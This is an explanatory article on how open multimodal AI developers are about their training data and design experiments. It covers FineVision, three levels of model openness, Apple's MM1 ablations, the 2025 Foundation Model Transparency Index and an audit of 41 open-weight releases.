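Most teams can't afford to record thousands of hours of speech, but they can reuse published data. Public image datasets are scattered and come in incompatible formats. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) combines more than 200 of them into a collection of 24 million samples and 17 million images. The team was led from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

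The team gathered the datasets from hosting sites, code repositories, project pages and personal cloud storage. For each dataset, Anthropic's Claude helped write a program that turned the annotations into conversations, and a person checked the program and a sample of its output. The team then discarded damaged images, removed empty answers and garbled text, and looked for near-duplicates.

To test the collection, Wiedmann and colleagues trained the same 460-million-parameter model on FineVision and on three earlier open collections, for 20,000 steps each, and averaged the scores on 11 benchmarks:

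| Training collection | Samples | Average score | FineVision's relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 3.9 million | 35.9 | 38.4% |
| The Cauldron | 1.8 million | 38.9 | 27.7% |
| Cambrian-7M | 7.1 million | 44.6 | 11.4% |
| FineVision | 24.3 million | 49.6 | |

The percentages are relative, so the gain of 11.4 per cent over Cambrian-7M is about five points. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of careful cleaning from that of size and variety. Variety probably matters a good deal, since the team got worse results when it kept only samples with high quality ratings. The experiment used a 460-million-parameter model, which is far smaller than those most people use, and the advantage might be different in a larger one.

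The FineVision paper also reports train–test overlap, which open-weight reports tend to omit. Wiedmann and colleagues compared every training image with the images in 66 public benchmarks. About 1 per cent of FineVision's images had a near match, compared with 2 to 3 per cent in the other three collections. When they removed these images and trained again, the model trained on FineVision lost 1.6 points and those trained on the other collections lost 2.7 to 3.7. They kept the matching images in the released dataset because a similar image doesn't prove that a test question leaked, but they also released the tools for finding such images.

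The collection also includes data of the kind Ai2 had tried to exclude, generated by proprietary models. Its sources include TextOCR-GPT4V and ShareGPT-4o, whose names indicate that OpenAI's models wrote the annotations.

### Three levels of openness

Glória-Silva and colleagues, who built the Portuguese model AMALIA-VL, sort image-and-text models into three levels of openness. At the lowest level, the developer releases the weights and little else. At the middle level, which includes Molmo2-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, the image-and-text data is public, but the model starts from a language model trained on private data. At the highest level, which includes AMALIA-VL and Molmo2-O-7B, the language model is also fully open.

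A university group could repeat the image training of a middle-level model and get something close to the original, but it could not repeat the language training, which can account for most of the computation, as it does in Qwen3-VL. If the model misreads Portuguese road signs, the group can search the image data for road signs, but it can't find out how much Portuguese was in the language model's training data.

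Even a model at the highest level can depend on undisclosed data, because the classification doesn't consider the vision encoder. AMALIA-VL uses Google's SigLIP 2, whose training images are private. Gemma and Qwen models also generated much of AMALIA-VL's image training data. A group with every file that the Portuguese team plans to release could reproduce the team's own work, but not the Google and Alibaba work it depends on.

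Moving up a level usually costs performance. These are average scores on 18 benchmarks in European Portuguese:

| Model | What is public | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Weights | 65.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | Weights and image data | 60.9 |
| AMALIA-VL, final version | Weights, image data and language model's data | 55.1 |
| Molmo2-8B | Weights and image data | 50.8 |
| Molmo2-O-7B | Weights, image data and language model's data | 43.9 |

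The two Molmo models give the cleanest comparison because they come from the same project. The version with a fully open language model scored 6.9 points lower. Part of that gap may be due to differences in the language models' ability in Portuguese, and it could be smaller in English.

### Opening up a single stage

A team can also make one stage of training public without rebuilding the parts that remain private. Sarch and colleagues, at Princeton, did this for reinforcement learning, because developers of open-weight models such as Qwen3-VL don't release the data or code for that stage. They chose 59 of more than 250 public datasets and selected 600,000 questions from them, divided equally among six kinds of task, such as reading charts and locating objects. Training five finished models on these questions raised their average scores on 30 benchmarks by 2.9 to 5.4 points.

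One of the five, the ordinary 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, scored 3.8 points higher after the public training than Alibaba's own reasoning version of the same model. This is good evidence that a private reinforcement-learning recipe isn't essential for strong results. Sarch and colleagues also report that training on equal shares of the six tasks worked better than the other mixtures they tried, which anyone can check because the questions and code are public.

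They call the resulting models "fully open", although most of the models' knowledge comes from Alibaba's undisclosed data. They use the same label for Molmo and LLaVA, which Glória-Silva and colleagues place a level lower unless the language model is also open. A reader who sees "fully open" on a model's web page still has to check which stages the label covers.

The dependence on other companies' models has changed too. In October, *MMVistaReason* (Lin, Lin et al., 2026) published 528,000 training examples with reasoning written by three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Each question went to the smallest of the three that could answer it correctly. Qwen3.5's training data remains unknown, but its weights are public, so another team can run the same models to check or extend the examples. That isn't possible with captions from a closed model once the developer has changed or withdrawn the model.

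### What full openness costs

The Portuguese comparison included no closed models, so it doesn't show how far fully open models trail the best closed ones. They must generally trail by more than the best open-weight models do, which is an estimated three to ten months in general ability. One exception is pointing, a skill for which Ai2 had collected unusual data and at which Molmo 2 beats Gemini 3 Pro.

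The cost depends on how many existing components a team reuses. Wiedmann and colleagues needed about 640 GPU-hours for each of their test models, and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 was cheap because other organisations had already paid for its language model. Glória-Silva and colleagues used up to 128 GPUs at a public supercomputing centre. A team that wanted a fully open model would also have to pay to train its own language model and encoder, or use the few that institutes such as Ai2 have released.

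Developers often cannot redistribute the images in their datasets, because other people own them. *LAION-400M* (2021) describes a release of image URLs and captions with a program for downloading the images, and *DataComp* (2023) takes the same approach. As with Apertus 1.5, some of the URLs stop working. Other images may have changed, so DataComp includes a digital fingerprint of each one, which lets downloaders detect substitutions. A public list can also lead people to harmful material, as LAION's did.

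Licences narrow the choice of data further, because many image datasets allow research but not commercial use. The Portuguese team wanted data that anyone could use for any purpose, so it left out parts of an InternVL3.5 dataset that came from restricted sources. It took many of its pictures from a public-domain collection of 12 million, while LAION's English collection has almost 200 times as many.

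## Publishing the experiments behind design choices

A fully open release lets other people rebuild a model, but it may not explain why the developer built it that way. For example, it may not show whether the data mixture came from many careful experiments or one person's guess. Developers can publish their experiments without releasing the model, which is realistic even for companies that would never give away their weights.

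In March 2024, Apple published the experiments behind the design of its MM1 models. McKinzie and colleagues complained that other developers had not explained their design choices, and aimed to record lessons that would stay useful after MM1's components became outdated.

### How Apple tested MM1's design

Training a full-size model for every option would have cost too much, so the team worked mainly with a small one. It had a language model of 1.2 billion parameters, an encoder for images of 336 × 336 pixels, and a connector that passed on 144 tokens per image. The researchers changed one component at a time, retrained the model and averaged its scores on eight image-captioning and visual question-answering benchmarks. They ran each test with zero, four and eight worked examples in the prompt.

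This is a controlled comparison because only one thing differs between the two models. If several things differ at once, the comparison is confounded, and nobody can tell which difference caused the result.

For the encoder tests the team used a larger language model, of 2.9 billion parameters. These are the gains from three of the changes, in points:

| Change to the encoder | No examples | Four examples | Eight examples |
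|---|---|---|---|
| Image size from 224 to 336 pixels | +3.0 | +3.7 | +3.8 |
| Twice as many parameters | +0.6 | +1.3 | +1.4 |
| Synthetic captions added to its training data | 0.0 | +3.0 | +2.2 |

McKinzie and colleagues ranked image resolution first, then the encoder's loss (the objective it learns from) and size, and then its training data. Their scores support putting resolution first, but the rest of the order is less certain. Whenever the prompt included examples, the synthetic captions in the encoder's training data improved scores more than doubling its size did.

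The evidence on the encoders' training loss is also weak. Encoders trained to match pictures with captions usually did slightly better than encoders trained to reconstruct pictures, but the second group were trained on less than half as much data. The team called this comparison inconclusive, and readers can question the ranking because Apple published the scores.

The connector's design made little difference, but passing on more tokens per image raised the scores.

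### Mixing the three kinds of data

The team then varied the training mixture. As the share of captioned images went up, the score with no examples in the prompt rose from 25.8 to 39.3. With eight examples, the score stayed above 61 only when at least half of the image data came from interleaved documents, and it fell to 45 when none did. McKinzie and colleagues explain that such a document contains several pictures with related text, much like a prompt that includes worked examples. They also point out that three of the eight test sets are captioning tasks, which favours training on captions.

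These tests, along with others on the amount of text, led to the final mixture of 45 per cent captions, 45 per cent interleaved documents and 10 per cent text.

Apple next scaled the design up to 30 billion parameters. Nobody can afford to try many learning rates at that size, so the researchers found the best rate for models of 9 million to 1.2 billion parameters and fitted a curve:

$$\eta = 0.575\,N^{-0.4214}$$

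Here η is the highest learning rate used in training and N is the number of parameters. The formula gives a rate about 62 per cent lower for a model ten times as large, and a rate of 0.000022 at 30 billion parameters. Any lab can use or test the formula without having MM1.

The paper also reports that, in early experiments, changing the random seed that determines the order of the training data noticeably affected the resulting models. The team therefore used the same order for every model outside the mixture tests. This made the comparisons fairer, but it also means readers can't tell whether a gain of half a point would hold with a different order.

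Apple did not release MM1's weights, its in-house starting models or its internal web collections, so outsiders can repeat the experiments only on their own models.

### What later work confirmed and changed

Apple itself revised the mixture six months later. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *MM1.5*, first replaced the text with a better collection, which raised the average on knowledge tests by 0.85 points. Then they changed the proportions:

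| Type of data | MM1 | MM1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Captioned images | 45% | 50% |
| Interleaved documents | 45% | 10% |
| Text only | 10% | 40% |

The new proportions added another 0.99 points on knowledge, 0.85 on reading text in images and about 1.4 on locating objects. Scores on tasks with several images fell by 0.05.

The first experiment may still have been sound. In 2024, McKinzie and colleagues chose their mixture by testing models straight after pre-training, mostly with worked examples in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested theirs after fine-tuning, and suspected that gains on the earlier kind of test might not carry over to the finished model. A team that copied the 45–45–10 split without knowing which test had produced it could easily have ended up with a mixture poorly suited to its finished model.

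Zhang and colleagues were also less sure about synthetic captions. Adding them to MM1's pre-training mixture had raised scores by 2.4 and 4 points when the prompt included examples. For MM1.5, the team tried two public sets of synthetic captions in an extra training stage and found no conclusive evidence that they worked better than simpler text-recognition data.

The finding on resolution has lasted better. MM1.5 separates the effect of image resolution from that of the number of tokens per image. At 810 tokens per image, increasing the resolution from 1.3 to 4.1 megapixels raised the score on text-heavy images from 57.6 to 58.3. At 4.1 megapixels, increasing the number of tokens from 810 to 1,440 raised it further, to 59.8.

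Microsoft found a much larger effect on computer screens, where buttons and labels are tiny. Aneja, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report*, trained a 5-billion-parameter test version of their model with several ways of handling images. Raising the limit from 2,048 to 3,600 tokens per image increased the score on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test using high-resolution screenshots, from 9.2 to 17.5. The score on MathVista, a test of math problems with pictures, fell slightly, from 45.2 to 44.9. The French company Mistral similarly reported in *Pixtral 12B* (2024) that its variable-resolution encoder did much better than a fixed-resolution one on charts and documents, and about the same on ordinary photographs. Higher resolution therefore matters more for a model that will read documents than for one that will describe photographs.

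Apple's MM1 experiments began with a language model that had already been trained on a large amount of text. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Language Modeling* that this makes it hard to distinguish what a model learns from multimodal training from what it had already learned from text. They instead trained models from scratch, on about 520 billion tokens of text and the same amount of other material. Adding video without captions did not make the models worse at predicting ordinary text, but adding captioned images made them slightly worse. The researchers suspect the captions are the cause, because they differ so much from other writing.

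Seven months later, in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026) still described the science of these mixtures as "largely absent or gatekept". They ran 268 experiments with text, images and audio, on models of up to 8.3 billion parameters. In their models, text and images do interfere with each other, and images interfere with audio most of all. Audio barely affects text or images.

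The two teams represent images differently, which may explain why they disagree about text and images. Khandelwal and colleagues turn each picture into codes from a fixed list, as Apertus 1.5 does, while Tong and colleagues use continuous vectors. Because both teams published their set-ups, others can test this explanation.

Khandelwal and colleagues also measured what happens when a developer runs out of fresh images or recordings and has to repeat old ones. They model the value of repetition as

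$$\phi(r) = 1 + R\left(1 - e^{-(r-1)/R}\right)$$

where r is the number of passes over the data and φ is how many passes' worth of fresh data they are equivalent to. One pass counts in full, each further pass adds less, and the total can never exceed 1 + R. For images and audio, they found very little benefit after the second pass. Five passes over 5 billion tokens did worse than a single pass over about 15 billion. Anyone planning a speech model can use that result to decide whether to pay for more recordings.

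There is still no agreed training mixture. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) compares many ratios for models that both read and create images, and arrives at 70 per cent language, 25 per cent visual understanding and 5 per cent image generation.

### Why comparing whole models can't assign credit

Suppose a developer adds data on mathematics and on using computers, and the new model scores higher than the old one. The developer knows that the package worked, but not which part of it did. Aneja and colleagues ran the extra experiments needed to find out. They gave their test model either 450,000 or 850,000 computer-use records, and either 150,000 maths records or the same records three times over. These are the scores on ScreenSpot-V2, a test of finding things on a screen:

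| | Maths records once | Maths records three times |
|---|---|---|
| 450,000 computer-use records | 48.2 | 48.3 |
| 850,000 computer-use records | 60.0 | 63.1 |

Had Microsoft published only the first and last of these four models, readers would have seen a gain of 14.9 points after two changes. The other two models allow them to divide it up:

$$14.9 = 11.8 + 0.1 + 3.0$$

The extra computer-use data alone adds 11.8 points, and the repeated maths data alone adds 0.1. The remaining 3.0 points appear only when the model gets both. A reader who saw only the total gain of 14.9 points could not tell how much each change contributed, and a developer could attribute the whole gain to its maths data.

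Real models usually differ from their predecessors in far more than two ways. Ten changes that can each be included or left out make 1,024 possible combinations, and comparing the finished model with its predecessor tests only two of them. A developer can instead remove one change at a time from the finished model, which takes eleven training runs, including one for the complete model. This is practical at small scale, but it can mislead when the effect of one change depends on another.

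Readers can also use the four scores to check Microsoft's conclusion that more maths data improves both maths and computer use. This holds with the larger set of computer-use records, where the MathVista score also rose, from 37.3 to 38.9. With the smaller set, the MathVista score fell from 37.4 to 36.0. Aneja and colleagues report one score per combination, so chance could explain differences of this size. They also say that performance tended to rise with the total amount of data, and that the trade-offs may differ at larger scale.

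Microsoft released the model's weights and fine-tuning code along with these experiments, and promised part of the training data.

### When adding one dataset changes everything else

Even a test of a single dataset can be confounded. If a team adds a large collection of scanned documents, the total amount of training goes up and every other kind of data becomes a smaller share of it. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DecoupleMix*, tested this at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, by adding one text-recognition dataset in three ways:

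| How the team added the dataset | Text recognition | General understanding | Average of all 16 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| On top of the existing data | +1.5 | −1.1 | +0.1 |
| In place of other text-recognition data | +0.5 | −2.3 | −0.3 |
| With total and category shares fixed, and the category rebalanced | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

With the shares fixed, the new dataset and the rebalancing it caused added about 0.3 points. The first row shows a larger gain of 1.5 points, but Xie and colleagues attribute it to the bigger share of text-recognition data in that run, so that row alone would overstate the dataset's effect.

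With the third method, the score on one general benchmark, MME, fell by 2.3 points, but the average doesn't show this because scores on others in the same group rose. An effect of 0.3 is also too small to rely on without repeated runs.

The larger experiments are more convincing. The team compared its chosen mixture with the common practice of pooling all data that passes a quality check, using 2.5 billion training tokens for each. The pooled data scored 56.6 on average. Improving the balance between categories raised this to 57.1, and improving the choices within each category raised it to 58.2. On a 32-billion-parameter model, the same mixture scored 62.7 and pooling scored 61.5.

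Xie and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model scored 62.5 on average, the same as the Qwen3-VL model of that size. They call this comparison "descriptive rather than causal" because the two models differ in data, scale and training. They don't list the final shares in their data mixture or name the datasets, so another team can copy the search procedure but not the mixture it produced.

### How often developers test their claims

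Experiments like these seem to be unusual. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 technical reports on open-weight language models, chosen at random from 64 linked in the documentation of Hugging Face's main software library. For each report he listed the features of the architecture or training that the developers presented as new, and looked for evidence that each one helped. Twelve reports made no such claim. The other 28 made 73 claims between them:

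| Evidence for the claim | Number of claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled comparison, with model size, data and training tokens matched | 19 | 26% |
| Confounded comparison | 20 | 27% |
| No comparison | 34 | 47% |

Eleven of the 28 reports had a controlled test of at least one claim, and four had one for every claim. The report on LongCat-Flash made nine claims and had a controlled test for none. Türkoğlu found no clear trend over time.

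Many of the reports also omitted basic facts about training. Twenty-nine of the 40 gave the number of training tokens, 12 gave the training compute, and only two described the data mixture well enough for others to rebuild it. Only one, on Ai2's text model OLMoE, gave all three.

Türkoğlu cites a 2021 study in which Narang and colleagues tested many proposed improvements to the Transformer in one shared program and found that most did not help. So an untested feature may still work, but its presence in a successful model is weak evidence that it contributed to the success.

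Türkoğlu's numbers need some caution because they rely on language models' readings of the reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each read every report, and Grok 4.7 settled their disagreements, which affected 33 of the 73 claims. A program checked that every quotation appeared in the report, but no person has yet checked whether the models interpreted the quotations correctly.

The count of two usable data mixtures is the least certain. The two models agreed on 30 of the 40 reports, which sounds respectable until one allows for luck. Cohen's kappa does this:

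$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.30 for the data mixture, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 26 reports. It was higher, at 0.67, for the type of evidence for a claim, but that figure covers only the 51 claims that both models found.

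Türkoğlu also drew the sample from language models, not multimodal models specifically, and left out 80 architectures whose documentation links to no paper. Five of the 40 reports cover models that handle images or sound: Aria, Emu3, Kosmos-2.5, Moshi and Phi-4-multimodal. These five reports contain 11 claims. Three of the claims had a controlled test, all about Moshi, a speech model. That proportion is similar to the whole sample's, but five reports are too few to say much about the field.

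### Seven rules for reports

Türkoğlu proposes seven rules for developers. His counts show how often the 40 reports already followed the first five.

| Rule | Current practice |
|---|---|
| 1. Test each new part by training with and without it, or say that nobody did. | 4 of the 28 reports with claims tested all of them |
| 2. Report more than one training run, or say that there was only one. | 4 of 40 reported several runs or the spread between them |
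| 3. Rerun rival models under the same test conditions, and mark any scores copied from elsewhere. | 8 of 40 reran them |
| 4. Make the model available for outside testing, and report any results. | 8 of 40 included an outside evaluation |
| 5. Give the data mixture, token count and training compute. | 1 of 40 gave all three |
| 6. Separate new parts from borrowed ones, credit the source, and put the usual name beside any new name. | Not counted |
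| 7. Describe how the code differs from that of the most similar public model. | Not counted |

Multimodal developers can follow some of these rules. Aneja and colleagues ran all the rival models themselves and said they would publish the logs. Khandelwal and colleagues trained their smallest and largest models with three random seeds each, and found that the prediction error varied by less than 0.3 per cent. They then used a single seed for everything else and said so. Apple's MM1 does well on the first rule but fails the fourth, because nobody outside the company can test the model.

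A fair objection to the first two rules is that they can require a lot of computation. Türkoğlu suspects that teams would rather spend computation on a better model than on a cleaner experiment, although he didn't measure their motives. The amount needed varies enormously. ByteDance's experiments took about 3,500 GPU-hours in total, while Khandelwal and colleagues used roughly 300,000 hours on more advanced chips. When a test would take too much computation, the first rule only requires the developer to say that nobody ran it. But a developer that says so will look less sure of its work than a rival that doesn't mention it.

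## How developers score when outsiders count disclosures

Türkoğlu counted one kind of disclosure, the evidence behind design claims. The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), led from Stanford University, is much broader. Since 2023 its researchers have scored AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering subjects from training data to whistleblower protection. *What Carries Forward?*, an audit by Islam and Zaman (2026), applies 24 of these indicators to 41 models with downloadable weights. Readers can use the index and the audit to test whether developers who release their weights are also more open about training. Both are weaker evidence about images and sound, because the index scores whole companies and the audit covers mostly text models.

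### How the index works

Each indicator has a definition, notes on what earns the point and a sample answer. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover the resources behind a model, such as data, computing and methods, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use. The requirements can be strict. Islam and Zaman quote the rule for data size, which requires a developer to give the amount to one significant figure and break it down by modality.

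Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies for the 2025 edition. Seven wrote a report on their own flagship model, addressing each indicator. For six others, the researchers compiled the report from public documents. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 also searched those documents. On average, it found material the human searchers had missed on 13 indicators per company and missed material they had found on eight.

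Two researchers then scored every indicator separately and agreed on 89 per cent of the 1,300 decisions. The companies saw their draft scores and could correct the evidence or add to it. Their responses raised the average score by almost ten points and AI21 Labs's score by 19.

### The 2025 scores

The latest edition appears to be the one that the university's AI institute announced on 9 December 2025, in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. These are the 2025 results, using final scores:

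| Company and model | Input | Weights | Score out of 100 | Change since 2024 | Data and compute, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Text | Open | 95 | +31 | 26 |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | Text, images | Closed | 72 | +16 | 18 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | Text | Open | 66 | Down by less than 10 | 13 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Text, images | Closed | 46 | −5 | 3 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Text, images, audio, video | Closed | 41 | −6 | 5 |
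| Amazon, Nova Premier | Text, images, video | Closed | 39 | −2 | 3 |
| OpenAI, o3 | Text, images | Closed | 35 | −14 | 1 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Text | Open | 32 | New | 7 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Text, images | Open | 31 | −29 | 7 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | Text | Open | 26 | New | 4 |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | Text, images | Closed | 18 | −37 | 0 |
| Midjourney, V7 | Text, images | Closed | 14 | New | 0 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | Text | Closed | 14 | New | 1 |

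The last column adds up the points each company received for disclosing how it acquired its data, what the data contained, and how much computing the training took. It is calculated from the percentages Wan and colleagues give for each subject.

The seven companies from Anthropic to Alibaba form a middle group with an average score of 36. Five of them belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

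Anthropic leads this group, although it earned hardly any points for training. It earned every available point for its acceptable-use policy and its rules on how the model should behave, and four of the five for safeguards added in training. Its system cards also emphasize these areas.

### Do open weights go with openness about training?

The five companies with downloadable flagship models averaged 50, and the eight with closed flagships averaged 35. IBM and AI21 Labs account for most of the difference. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, the three most influential open-weight developers in the index, averaged 30. Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI each scored higher than any of those three.

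A company's score seems to depend more on who its customers are than on whether it releases its model weights. IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon, which sell mainly to other businesses, averaged 68, while the other nine companies averaged 29. Among those nine, the three open-weight developers averaged 30 and the six closed ones 28, so releasing weights made almost no difference. Wan and colleagues suggest that businesses want to know about a model's training data and safeguards before they buy, because they take on some of the model's risks when they build a product on it. With only 13 companies, one unusual firm can shift any of these averages substantially.

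Total scores are also a poor guide to openness about training, because about two-thirds of the indicators concern other things. On data and compute, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which release model weights, averaged 6 points out of 26, while Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI averaged 3. Developers who release weights tend to describe their training a little more fully, but even they missed more than three-quarters of these points.

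Writer, which keeps its weights private, earned 18 of the 26. It disclosed its training compute and put the cost of its models at $7–8 million. IBM, which earned all 26, put the cost of an 8-billion-parameter Granite model at about $10 million. These are small sums for the industry. Wan and colleagues observe that the companies whose models are thought to have used the most compute disclose the least about it. IBM has shown that a company can answer nearly every question, but Google might lose more by doing the same.

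Google defended its silence on compute in its own report to the index. It argued that a figure for training compute could help competitors and bad actors once they also had the parameter count, the architecture and a summary of the data. Rearranging the rule of thumb for training compute shows what a rival could do with two of these numbers:

$$D \approx \frac{C}{6N}$$

Anyone who knows a model's training compute and parameter count can estimate the number of training tokens. This is a fair reason to withhold one of the two, but Google withheld all three figures for Gemini 2.5. Anthropic's explanation was less specific, repeating the same sentence about protecting "competitive advantages and intellectual property" for 27 of the 100 indicators.

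### Why the yearly averages are hard to compare

The researchers changed almost everything about the index between the two editions, so the drop from 58 to 41 doesn't necessarily mean that developers became less open.

The earlier rise from 37 to 58 also owed a lot to a change of method. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* describes the first edition, in which Meta's Llama 2 scored highest and Amazon's Titan Text scored lowest, with 12 points. For that edition, the researchers searched for public information on ten developers. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), they scored 14 developers on the same 100 indicators but had the companies submit reports. On average, each company made new information public on about 17 indicators. Readers learned more as a result, but companies released much of this information because the researchers had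 requested it.

In 2025, Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones, often with a stricter standard. For example, a company could once earn a point by loosely describing what its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it deliberately trained for.

How the researchers gathered evidence also changed again. Every company wrote its own report in 2024, but only seven did in 2025. Those seven averaged 54, and the other six averaged 25. The average among companies that wrote their own reports therefore fell by only four points, from 58 to 54, although the companies were not all the same in both years.

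Some of the gap between 54 and 25 arises because facts like a team's organisation chart are seldom public unless someone requests them. But companies that wrote reports also seem to be more open. Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators that depend on something already public, such as training code or terms of use. The companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of the six points, and the others averaged 3.5.

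Mistral's 37-point fall had several causes. Its flagship was the downloadable Mistral 7B in 2024 and a closed model in 2025, and the company also stopped writing its own report. Meta's 29-point fall is better evidence of growing secrecy, because Meta wrote its own report in both years and kept an open-weight flagship. Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report, and it lost points for not describing its training stages and objectives, among other things.

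The strongest evidence that disclosure has declined is that some companies stopped publishing specific facts, which changes to the indicators can't explain. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but didn't name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data (1.2 trillion tokens) and its training compute in 2024, but neither in 2025.

Fewer companies now cooperate with the index. Stanford CRFM, which runs it, reports in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) that 74 per cent of the companies it contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, compared with 30 per cent in 2025. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer.

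### An audit of 41 open releases

Islam and Zaman avoided some of these problems by keeping both the indicators and the way they gathered evidence the same throughout. They applied 24 pre-training indicators to 41 releases from 17 model families. Each release had to have downloadable weights and, with two exceptions, an official paper or technical report. GPT-5.6 reviewed the documents first, and both researchers then checked every decision. The second checker could see the first one's decisions, so the audit doesn't show how often two readers working independently would agree.

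Of the releases, 27 were open-weight and 14 were fully open. The open-weight group averaged 5.19 points out of 24, and the fully open group averaged 16.07. The best open-weight releases scored 10, below the lowest fully open score of 14.

Islam and Zaman point out that their definitions partly produce this gap. They classed a release as fully open if its developer provided training code and the data (or enough information to rebuild the data), and two of the 24 indicators reward exactly that. Four more concern licensed data and data from a company's own users. A developer can earn those points by stating that it used none, which is easy for a research institute without a chatbot business. Their published counts allow the gap to be divided up:

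| Indicators | Open-weight average | Fully open average |
|---|---|---|
| Training code and rebuildable data (2) | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Licensed data and user data (4) | 0.2 | 3.9 |
| Everything else (18) | 5.0 | 10.2 |
| All 24 | 5.2 | 16.1 |

About half of the gap comes from those six indicators. Fully open releases still earned twice as many points on the other 18, so the definitions don't explain the whole difference. For example, all 14 fully open releases earned every point on how developers filtered and cleaned their data, while only six of the 27 open-weight releases explained how the data was cleaned.

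No fully open release gave the share of each language in its data in the required form, and only three gave the share of each subject area. A researcher could calculate these figures from the released data. None of the 41 releases earned the point for train–test overlap, which requires an overlap figure for every benchmark the developer reports.

Some of the zeros are misleadingly harsh, because under yes-or-no scoring a release that narrowly misses the standard gets the same score as one with no information. Meta's report on Llama 3 states the training compute, but Islam and Zaman gave it no point because it doesn't explain how Meta measured or estimated the figure. Fully open developers also scored zero on whether outsiders can inspect their data, even though many publish it, because the indicator requires a developer to name an independent organisation that has access.

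### What happens from one release to the next

Islam and Zaman also compared each release with the next one in its family, making 24 comparisons across ten families. Scores fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. In total, later releases gained 28 points and lost 38.

Llama 2 lost seven points that Llama 1 had earned, and Falcon 2 lost six that the first Falcon models had earned. Together these make up a third of all the points lost. Five of the other drops were a single point each. Some families' scores have fallen steadily. For example, DeepSeek's first three releases scored 6 each, and the next three scored 5, 4 and 3.

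A developer could lose a point without deleting anything, because Islam and Zaman credited an earlier report only if the later one stated that the same description still applied. If a team kept its old filtering method but didn't mention it, the new release lost the point. As a low-effort remedy, they suggest that developers list with every release which earlier descriptions still hold and which have changed.

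The Llama family shows why the total score can mislead:

| Subject (points available) | Llama 1 | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How Meta acquired the data (7) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| How it processed the data (3) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| What the data contained (5) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Compute (4) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Methods (3) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total, including two other indicators | 10 | 6 | 8 |

For Llama 1, Meta named seven sources and gave each one's share of the training data. Common Crawl made up 67 per cent, C4 (a cleaned version of an earlier crawl) 15 per cent, and the rest came from GitHub, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. For Llama 2, Meta said only that it had used a new mix of publicly available sources. In the Llama 3 report, it gave shares again, but only for broad categories.

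The total partially recovered, from 6 for Llama 2 to 8 for Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1 gained three points for data processing and one for hardware, but lost two that Llama 2 had earned for disclosing its mix of languages and whether it used Meta's own user data. Meta also did not go back to naming its data sources. Outsiders could therefore learn more than before about how Meta cleaned its data, but less about where the data came from.

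A score can stay the same even when disclosures change. Ai2's OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but OLMo 3 gained three points, including one for the subject areas in its data, and lost three others, including one for training compute. Such offsetting was fairly uncommon. Of the 13 comparisons in which the score rose or held steady, ten involved no losses.

### How much of this applies to multimodal models

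The index scores each company on one flagship model, which Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists. Alibaba's score of 26 is for Qwen 3, which handles only text, so it doesn't reflect the detailed report on Qwen3-VL. Google's score of 41 is for Gemini 2.5, not its open-weight Gemma models. The index also excludes non-profit and academic developers, so it omits Ai2's Molmo and the Swiss Apertus models, two of the best-documented multimodal families.

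Eight of the 13 flagships accept images. Their developers averaged 37, compared with 47 for the developers of the five text-only models. Without IBM, the text-only average drops to about 35, so the scores are not good evidence that companies are more secretive about multimodal models. They do confirm that most companies disclose little about such models. Of the eight developers, only Meta and Writer earned any points for describing the contents of their training data. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral and OpenAI earned none for basic information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

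The indicators miss much of what matters for these models. None specifically covers how a picture or a sound reaches the language model, and none covers ablations, so Apple could have published every experiment behind MM1 without earning a point for them.

Islam and Zaman set out to cover text models, and when a model family also included multimodal versions, they kept the text version if they could separate it. The only entry labelled multimodal, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, scored 3, compared with 7 for the earlier, text-only Phi-4. The newer release lost all three points for data processing and one for how Microsoft acquired the data. One pair of models isn't enough to show that adding images makes developers disclose less.

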